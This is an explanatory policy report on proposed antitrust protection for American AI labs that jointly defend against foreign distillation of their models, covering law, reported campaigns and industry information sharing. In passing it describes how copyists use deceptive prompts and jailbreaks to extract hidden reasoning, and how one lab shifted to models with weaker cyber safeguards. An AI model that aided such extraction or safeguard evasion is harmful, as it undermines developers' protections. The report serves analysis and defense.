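# Antitrust protection for AI developers' joint defenses against foreign model copying and hostile foreign customers

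## What model copying is and why antitrust law bears on a joint response

Antitrust protection for joint AI defenses is a proposed change to American law that would let competing AI developers cooperate against foreign companies that copy their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each reported that outsiders harvest their models' answers in bulk, and OpenAI and Anthropic have named Chinese companies among them. The harvesters use the answers to train rival models. Each developer sees only the traffic on its own systems, so developers have reason to pool what they know. But antitrust law strictly limits agreements among competitors, especially about whom to serve. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Collaboration Act), that would exempt AI security work from part of that law. Supporters expect it to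 improve defenses, but a few large companies could use it to shut out legitimate competitors and customers in the name of national security.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the "teacher". Today it usually takes four steps. First, a developer sends the teacher many prompts chosen for the skill the student should learn, such as writing software. Second, the developer stores each prompt with the teacher's answer. Third, it removes duplicates, errors and weak answers, sometimes using the teacher to judge them. Fourth, it trains the student on the remaining data, adjusting the student's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

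Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The student traditionally learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible output, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. If the teacher gives a blurred photograph a 70 percent chance of showing a wolf and a 28 percent chance of showing a husky, the student gets more information than it would from the label "wolf" alone. The leading American models are closed-weight, meaning that customers can reach them only through the developer's service, and customers ordinarily get back text rather than probabilities. Someone who copies such a model therefore needs a great deal of text and enough computing power to train on it.

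The most valuable text to copy is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Many American developers hide it from users, and copiers use deceptive prompts to extract it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes using the teacher model as a grader. The student model attempts a hard problem, the teacher grades the attempt, and the grade guides the student's training, so the student need not imitate the teacher's sentences at all.

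During distillation, the teacher model's weights stay on its owner's computers. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot take a model wholesale. How much Chinese developers gain from it is disputed. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason they stay close behind American companies. CNAS argues that capable firms in a highly competitive market would not spend so much effort on a technique that did not help them. This is a fair inference that copying helps, but it does not show how much, and the security value of any joint defense depends on the amount.

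Distillation is also ordinary practice. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom ones, and academics distill commercial models in their research. Some companies also distill their rivals' models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and added, in testimony quoted by Sokhansanj, that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". *The distillation panic*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, calls the technique an industry standard and objects instead to hacking, faking identities, and "jailbreaking" (prompting a model past its restrictions).

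Adversarial distillation is distillation without the model owner's permission, usually through disguised or false accounts, to build a rival model. CNAS limits the term to copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under an adversary's control. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the largest American developers use for safety work, describes it more broadly. Its *Adversarial Distillation* covers "malicious actors" with covert or indirect access, often in breach of the owner's terms, regardless of nationality. An American start-up that secretly trained on a competitor's answers could fit the Forum's description but would fall outside CNAS's. This difference matters for antitrust because a joint defense built on the broader description could reach the labs' domestic rivals.

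Sokhansanj finds that no form of intellectual property fits model copying well. Copyright does not protect answers without a human author, distillation does not in itself practice a patented method, and a company can hardly claim as a trade secret the replies it sends to anyone with an account. A lab could still sue for breach of contract. It might also have a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, if copyists use false identities or get back in after the lab has cut them off. Labs that acted together against copyists would therefore be defending themselves against some conduct that is unlawful and some that is only unwelcome.

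A lab also can't easily tell someone copying its model from an ordinary customer. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the pattern that reveals copying, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. Legitimate businesses and researchers also send many repetitive prompts, and Toner warned that many measures against copying would probably flag some of these users too.

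### What Section 1 forbids and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. The maximum penalties, given in United States Code's *Monopolies and Combinations in Restraint of Trade* (2017), are a $100 million fine for a corporation and, for an individual, a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. Congress narrowed how the Act applies to export trade in 1982, so a joint refusal to sell that hurt only buyers abroad might not violate it. A foreign-owned company that does business inside the United States would have a stronger claim than those buyers.

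The Supreme Court long ago read the Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. Read literally, the ban would cover almost any business deal. Even two people who form a partnership restrain trade between themselves, according to a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without examining its effects. Courts usually treat price fixing, the division of markets and limits on output this way, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefit.

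Courts applying the rule of reason do not weigh safety, at least not directly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors gave the sponsors of the Collaboration Act input on the bill, states that public safety justifications fare poorly even under that test. Felstead is more hopeful and expects courts to uphold most joint safety work, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports. Felstead thinks uncertainty deters labs from this work, because a lab's lawyers weigh the cost of a lawsuit the lab might well win against a benefit it shares with its competitors.

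A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. In an FTC example, a purchasing manager has trouble with a supplier and hears that other companies have dropped it. The manager may drop it too, because a business can always choose its partners, so long as the choice is not part of an agreement with its competitors. Rivals do not break the law merely by watching one another and acting alike.

Companies that exchange information can coordinate without an explicit agreement. For example, if they know each other's planned prices, they can raise them together. Exchanging competitively sensitive information, such as future prices, product plans and data about particular customers, may therefore be illegal in itself. Using an intermediary does not remove this risk. The Department of Justice (DOJ) has warned employers that sharing sensitive pay information may be unlawful even when a third party handles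 it. Madhavi Singh, writing about a different AI security consortium in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, adds that an exchange can violate Section 1 even if no explicit price fixing follows.

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. DOJ can sue, and only DOJ can prosecute crimes. The FTC enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition", and it lists group boycotts among those methods. State attorneys general can sue under federal law for their residents or under their states' own antitrust laws. Private companies and individuals can also sue, and they bring most antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages, which are three times its proven loss, plus attorneys' fees. A reseller that lost $20 million in profit to an unlawful boycott would recover $60 million plus those fees. DOJ explains that Congress tripled damages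 to make these expensive cases worth bringing for private parties. A friendly administration in Washington would reduce the risk to AI developers but not remove it, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Three labs and one reseller

Suppose three American labs, A, B and C, sell access to closed-weight models, and a reseller in Singapore buys from all of them. The reseller sends its customers' requests through its own accounts, so the labs cannot see who the customers are. Most are translators and small software firms, but one may be a Chinese lab collecting training data. The example is invented, but Anthropic describes proxy services that mix copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests in this way.

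**Sharing evidence.** Lab A notices thousands of near-identical programming prompts from 300 of the reseller's accounts. It sends B and C threat indicators, which are evidence that helps another company spot the same actor. The indicators are network addresses, account details, the timing of the requests, and hashes of the prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text produces the same code, so the labs can check for matching prompts without showing each other what the customer wrote. B and C each search their own records and decide independently what to do about the reseller.

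An antitrust lawyer would see little danger here. The information is technical, it has no bearing on price, and nobody has promised anything. If someone did sue, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs could point out that the exchange left each of them free to keep the customer. The lawyer's advice would change if Lab A also attached its contract with the reseller, showing monthly volume and discount. The three labs compete for that account, and the discount is what they would need to know to stop competing for it. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributes the labs' caution to this kind of risk. It argues that work against distillation may involve sharing large amounts of user data, or other information that companies use to set prices.

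**Coordinating compliance with export rules.** Suppose the Commerce Department then adds the reseller to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American companies need a license to supply with controlled goods and technology. The listing might not oblige the labs to stop selling model access to the reseller because, according to CNAS, the department does not currently treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled item. If the rule plainly forbade those sales, all three labs would stop because the law required it, and they would have no agreement to defend under antitrust law.

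The three labs' lawyers could compare their interpretations of the government's rule at modest risk. If the labs also agreed to cut off any reseller in Singapore that didn't disclose its owners and customers, they would be competitors agreeing on terms of sale. The more this policy exceeds what the government requires, the less the labs can rely on the government's rule as a defense. A reseller with nothing to hide may also have good commercial reasons not to show its customer list to three companies that would like to sell to those customers directly.

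**Jointly refusing customers.** In the last version, the labs put the reseller on a shared blocklist, and none may serve it again until the others consent. This is a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with a particular customer, supplier or rival. Under FTC guidance, such agreements are most suspect when the participants together have market power and when the target is a price cutter or an existing competitor. The reseller may well sell access below the labs' own prices, and the Chinese lab behind it competes with all three. Singh warns that a concerted refusal to deal could be illegal per se. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted sellers of copied designs.

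Mistakes also do more harm when labs act jointly. Attribution, the judgment that a set of accounts belongs to a particular company or state, is often uncertain when the accounts go through a reseller. If Lab A makes a wrong attribution and acts alone, the translators and software firms it cuts off can move to Lab B, but if the labs act on a shared blocklist, Lab A's mistake cuts those customers off from all three suppliers at once.

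Once B and C have the indicators, each can block the reseller by itself, so the boycott would add to security only if one of them preferred to keep the revenue. CNAS thinks developers have little incentive to do that, since they would lose more by helping a competitor than they would earn from the sales. It finds weaker incentives to refuse sales among the cloud companies that also host the models, and among services that route requests to many models and earn money on volume. The security argument for protecting joint refusals is therefore weaker than the argument for protecting evidence sharing, and it is strongest for companies other than the developers.

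### What an exemption changes

An antitrust exemption, or safe harbor, is a statute that removes specified conduct from the scope of the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 cyber sharing law) does this for certain exchanges about threats to computer systems. Unlike milder measures, an exemption binds everyone who might sue over conduct within its limits.

The mildest option is guidance from DOJ and the FTC on how they will enforce the law. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they asked for public comment on replacements, with information and data sharing among the topics. Guidance would reassure the labs' lawyers, but private plaintiffs could still sue and a later administration could reverse it. A company can also ask DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the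 department intends to challenge a specific plan. Singh prefers these letters because they keep a regulator watching, and notes that DOJ issued them quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Just Security counters that the process often takes months. A letter also does not rule out a later case.

Congress has also given some joint conduct partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the government. Labs A, B and C could probably use it to develop a better copying detector under a formal contract. The Act would not protect the blocklist, because it excludes agreements that restrict whom the members supply.

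Even a full exemption may not end a lawsuit early. The Collaboration Act would work as an affirmative defense, which the accused company must prove. Labs sued by the reseller would have to show that they acted in good faith and only to address a risk that the bill covers. Proof of motive comes from emails and testimony, so the labs could still face a long and costly case before a judge accepted the defense. If plaintiffs instead had to disprove good faith, they would have a much harder time and would sue less often.

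The bill's protection for work against distillation also depends on who is copying. It applies only to theft by a "covered nation", which 10 U.S.C. 4872(f)(2) defines as China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and only where the copying poses a significant threat to national security. The three labs could argue for protection if a Chinese lab is behind the Singapore reseller, but if the traffic comes from a French start-up, they would have to persuade a court that they had honestly believed it came from a covered nation.

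Lab A can already cut off the reseller on its own suspicion, without an antitrust exemption. An exemption would not force an unwilling lab to share evidence, nor would it make distillation unlawful. It would also leave privacy law in place unless Congress changed that too. The Stored Communications Act restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, but CNAS considers it unsettled how the statute applies to sharing across a whole industry. Cloud companies have also made promises to their customers. Amazon's cloud business, for example, guarantees that it does not share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the companies that built the models.

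## The campaigns to copy American models, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the public evidence of copying comes from the American developers and the US government, and both want the copying stopped. They claim that someone harvested the models' answers in bulk, that particular Chinese companies did it, and that those companies' models are much better as a result. Each claim supports a different part of the case for joint defense. Developers can usefully exchange threat indicators as long as the harvesting is real, even if nobody knows who is behind it. They can fairly refuse a customer together only if they have correctly identified who did the harvesting. The security value of either measure depends on how much the copying improves the Chinese companies' models.

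### What the developers reported

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude reason through problems, grade answers, and write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

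Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A campaign can change that quickly, so a warning delayed several weeks by legal review may reach other labs too late to help.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

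| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Conduct that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Harvested Claude's step-by-step reasoning to train Qwen models; used Claude in its own AI research |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded Kimi customers' requests to Claude; harvested reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded some customers' requests to Claude; harvested reasoning |
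| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Harvested reasoning and had Claude clean and grade it |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | no count | no period given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | no count | no period given | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company |

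These totals cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with roughly 250,000 for Moonshot if Moonshot's total covers all three months.

The totals also include much that never became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, and Anthropic concluded that it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic during its main campaign to clean up reasoning it had already harvested. All of this use was unauthorized, but the totals do not measure how much of Claude's output was used to train rival models.

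OpenAI has published less. According to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' answers. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's first account, given on September 30, of a campaign it linked to Moonshot. The activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25 OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which would not make any single account look unusual. By July 28, when it shut the operation down, OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users. They had induced the model to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking its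 encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI found that other developers' models had the same weakness, and it passed information about the incident to the Frontier Model Forum.

Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models and called it intellectual property theft. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. That description could apply to copiers in any country, but Toner told the Senate that all three American developers had detected attacks by Chinese firms.

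### What the government alleged

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that China was using tens of thousands of disguised accounts to extract capabilities from American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, published extracts of the memo. On July 22, about a week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

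*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and objected that officials had offered no justification for it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Anthropic had in fact announced Fable 5 for general use on June 9, about five weeks before K3's launch. Five weeks is very little time to build a frontier model from nothing, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers during the last stages of training. Xian's point is therefore evidence that K3 is not a copy of Fable, but much weaker evidence that Moonshot didn't use some of Fable's output.

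OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled American models to make K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI's later accusation does little to settle the question, because the surge OpenAI reported came in the last week of July, when K3 was already on sale.

The fullest government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory of September 8, 2026, by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese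 government's knowledge. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through copying. They also repeat the claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models copied and the skills sought, but not the technical traces that led them to either company. Some entries are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after that period and long after R1's release in early 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain why the two models are listed, but their release dates would still fall outside the period the agencies give. Moonshot's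 list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it without a false account. The main accusation may still be correct, and the agencies may hold evidence they cannot publish, but a company contesting its place on an official blacklist would begin with these entries.

The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare suspicious activity with one another. This recommendation gives the labs a good argument that sharing evidence serves the public, but it does not protect them from private lawsuits.

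### Who sent the queries

There is strong evidence that bulk harvesting took place. Three developers reported it from their own records, and Chinese documents support their reports. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. These documents don't prove who opened the false accounts, but they are independent of the American labs' claims.

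The evidence against particular companies varies. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Its February case against MiniMax relied on metadata, shared infrastructure and traffic whose timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own systems corroborated some of them.

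Anthropic's later claim about MiniMax's shell company depends more on inference. The shell company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges. But a reseller might offer only American models because its customers can't easily get them elsewhere.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Labs have good reason to keep such details secret, since copyists could use them to avoid detection. But the accused company cannot rebut evidence it has not seen, which matters most if several labs refuse to serve it because of one lab's undisclosed evidence.

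Shared accounts make analysts more likely to blame the wrong company. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who had seen only part of that traffic could easily have made this mistake. SenseTime's case differs because it bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Those people had no part in the copying, and closing SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped the purchases.

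The accusers' lists also differ. Five companies appear on both Anthropic's list and the NSA, CISA and FBI list. StepFun appears only on the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only on Anthropic's. Labs that drew up a shared blocklist would have to decide whether one accuser was enough to block a company. When several accusers agreed, the labs would also have to find out whether each had reached its conclusion separately, because Lab B's accusation adds little evidence if it rests partly on Lab A's.

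After the dispute over K3, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry rejected the September advisory a day after it appeared, describing distillation as a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. These replies defend a technique that American labs also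 use, but they do not address the evidence about false accounts.

### How much the copying helped

Estimates of the American lead have fallen sharply. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, Frontier Model Forum executive director Chris Meserole estimated the lead at four to six months, down from 12 to 18. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cites a narrower measure from Stanford's AI Index. On Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between pairs of answers, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

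War on the Rocks calls distillation a major driver of this change. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Toner considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists and engineers. Toner also describes theft by other means. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files while working at Google, many about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, according to Axios' *China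 just erased America's AI lead* (2026). All of these could shorten the American lead, so one cannot tell from the length of the lead how much distillation contributed.

It is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's success came from distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, is clearly part of K3's success and "nothing close to the whole story". K3 is a very large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and size alone would account for some of its gains. Mowshowitz also notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A large and unusual boost from Fable's answers should have put K3 above that trend. But if Chinese labs have been distilling American models since 2024, earlier Chinese models benefited too, and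 the trend already includes the effect.

A lab could get stronger evidence than the trend line provides by training the same model twice, once with harvested answers and once without, and comparing the results. Anthropic reports that its own distillation research produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and similar skills from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for those gains. The finding makes it more plausible that the copying was worth the effort, but it doesn't show what Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

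This uncertainty affects how much a joint defense could have achieved. By the midpoints of Meserole's ranges, the American lead fell by about ten months. A perfect joint defense from the start would have preserved about two months of lead if distillation caused a fifth of that decline, or about five months if it caused half. Real defenses would preserve less because copyists would find other routes.

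### Security harm and commercial harm

Copying can harm security by spreading dangerous capabilities without their safeguards. American developers train their models to refuse help with, for example, biological weapons, and monitor how people use them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a copyist can reproduce a model's core capabilities without those protections. If the copyist then releases an open-weight model, nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it later.

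ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarizes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used American models' output to train smaller, specialized models that run on local computers. Papers and patents are evidence of research, not necessarily of working military systems. A small military research group may need too few answers to create the bulk pattern that labs look for, in which case sharing indicators would do little to stop it.

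The clearest security case is Zhipu's. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, the company built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect American models' solutions to them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, whose cyber safeguards hindered the effort. Its staff then turned to another American lab's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. Anthropic's stronger safeguards had moved much of the problem to a competitor, which an early warning from Anthropic could have helped. This is the strongest argument for protecting the exchange of evidence.

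Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivaled its Claude Mythos model in hacking ability (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Mythos is not open to the public, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill it. Zhipu may have gained a good deal from the models it could access, but it apparently did not reach that level by copying Mythos.

Commercial harm is the loss of sales and pricing power to cheaper rivals. Moonshot priced K3 well below competing American models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American labs were "clearly worried", and argued that their chief executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. On the customer side, nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington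 not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce.

Security harm can justify an antitrust exemption because courts currently give safety little direct weight under Section 1. Commercial harm is a much weaker reason. Antitrust law exists to protect customers who want a cheaper alternative, and an exemption based on lost sales would let the largest sellers act together against the companies offering one. Developers can reply that nobody will spend billions on a model that others can copy cheaply. This is the usual argument for patents and copyright, and Congress could address it by creating a legal right against unauthorized distillation. Any developer, large or small, could enforce that right in court, and the leading labs would not need permission to choose their customers jointly.

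The argument about export controls involves both security and commercial interests. Anthropic contends that distillation lets Chinese labs close a gap that American limits on chip sales were supposed to preserve. If the American lead matters for military reasons, losing it is a security harm. But the lead also lets American companies charge more, and almost any strong Chinese competitor would reduce it, even without copying.

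The Collaboration Act's national security requirement would leave courts to decide which copying campaigns are security threats, and the number of exchanges is not a reliable measure. Zhipu sought hacking skills directly, while Alibaba's far larger campaign mostly sought programming and other long, complex tasks. However, Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If a court accepted that finding for every frontier model, nearly any large copying campaign from a covered nation would qualify as a security threat, and the exemption would also cover most of the commercial dispute.

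## What rival labs already share through the Frontier Model Forum

The labs already cooperate without an antitrust exemption. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was sharing technical indicators of copying with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. By April 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying that violates their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). An exemption would be useful only to the extent that antitrust law limits this exchange.

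### The Forum and its agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023 as a nonprofit, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole, its executive director, told Congress that all six members are party to its voluntary information-sharing agreement.

The agreement dates from March 2025 and covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Members can share vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks. They can share threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or access it without permission, along with details of the suspected actors and their methods. They can also warn one another about dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. The Forum reports that members have exchanged such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

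Distillation only partly fits this agreement. Someone who copies a model through false accounts is gaining access without permission, but the Forum set up the exchange to address risks to public safety and security. If the labs look for any breach of their terms, as Bloomberg's description suggests, they could also catch American start-ups that endanger nobody. An exchange limited to state-linked foreign copying would be easier to defend in an antitrust case.

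The Forum's membership also has gaps. Just Security points out that it includes neither SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) nor any start-up or smaller company. The NSA, CISA and FBI say copyists use SpaceXAI's Grok models, but by Elon Musk's account, xAI has itself distilled OpenAI's models. If SpaceXAI joined, OpenAI would be sharing the signs it uses to detect copyists with a company that has copied it.

CNAS would admit the company anyway, because a forum that leaves out a major developer cannot see a whole campaign. It would also admit American routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many models. These services may know which customer sent a request, while the lab that receives it may see only that it came from the router. The Forum has announced plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

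### Why the labs do not share more

Meserole described the limits of the exchange at a House hearing on June 4, two months after Bloomberg's report. He told Representative Vince Fong that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and its members had not discussed how to counter it.

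Meserole spoke only for the Forum, so his answer doesn't rule out Anthropic sharing indicators directly with other labs. The distinction between identifying and countering also makes legal sense, because labs that discuss which accounts to close are nearing an agreement about whom to serve.

However, some countermeasures don't involve choosing customers. For example, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected copyists, so that the answers are less useful for training. Engineers could compare ways to do this without discussing any particular customer. If antitrust caution has stopped them from doing so, it has weakened security and done little to protect competition.

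Just Security calls antitrust fear a "central factor" in the labs' reluctance to work together, but says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. It reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their own lawyers' concerns. This evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the outcome. The labs would benefit from an exemption and fund the Forum, and the article was written by people who helped shape the bill. Meserole told the subcommittee that he was not advocating particular policies, but he asked for clearer antitrust guidance, especially on distillation.

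Supporters of an exemption also concede that much of the sharing is probably legal already. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* expects the exchange of narrow security information, such as signs of fraudulent account networks, to be legal under the rule of reason. But lawyers must examine each case separately, and cautious lawyers will slow or narrow the exchange.

Forum members share jailbreaks under the same antitrust law that makes them hesitate to share evidence of distillation. But a jailbreak is a fact about a model, while evidence of distillation is mostly about who customers are, how they pay and how much they use. Both antitrust and privacy lawyers worry about rivals exchanging such data. An antitrust exemption might therefore release much less evidence than its supporters expect if it left the Stored Communications Act and the cloud companies' confidentiality promises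 in place.

Labs also have their own reasons for secrecy. A lab that explains how it catches copyists also reveals what it fails to catch, and every additional company that knows the method could leak it. Meserole raised two further legal worries. Companies are unsure what security information export-control law lets them share, and when information they volunteer to the government might become public.

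Rivalry seems to be a weaker obstacle among the three largest labs. A Chinese competitor that improves by copying Claude also takes business from OpenAI and Google, so each lab benefits from warning the others. The three are also planning a joint body to set AI safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They would probably not attempt this if they were too hostile to cooperate or too afraid of antitrust law.

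Antitrust law is therefore a convincing explanation for the Forum's silence about joint countermeasures. It explains less of the caution about sharing evidence, because privacy law and secrecy would limit that sharing anyway.

### Which evidence would reveal a rival's business

CNAS divides the signs of distillation into four groups. Prompt signals concern what the user asks for, such as large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. Identity signals include email addresses, payment methods and the age of an account. Network signals show where requests come from, and behavioral signals show how accounts are used over time, such as whether they switch to a new model as soon as it appears.

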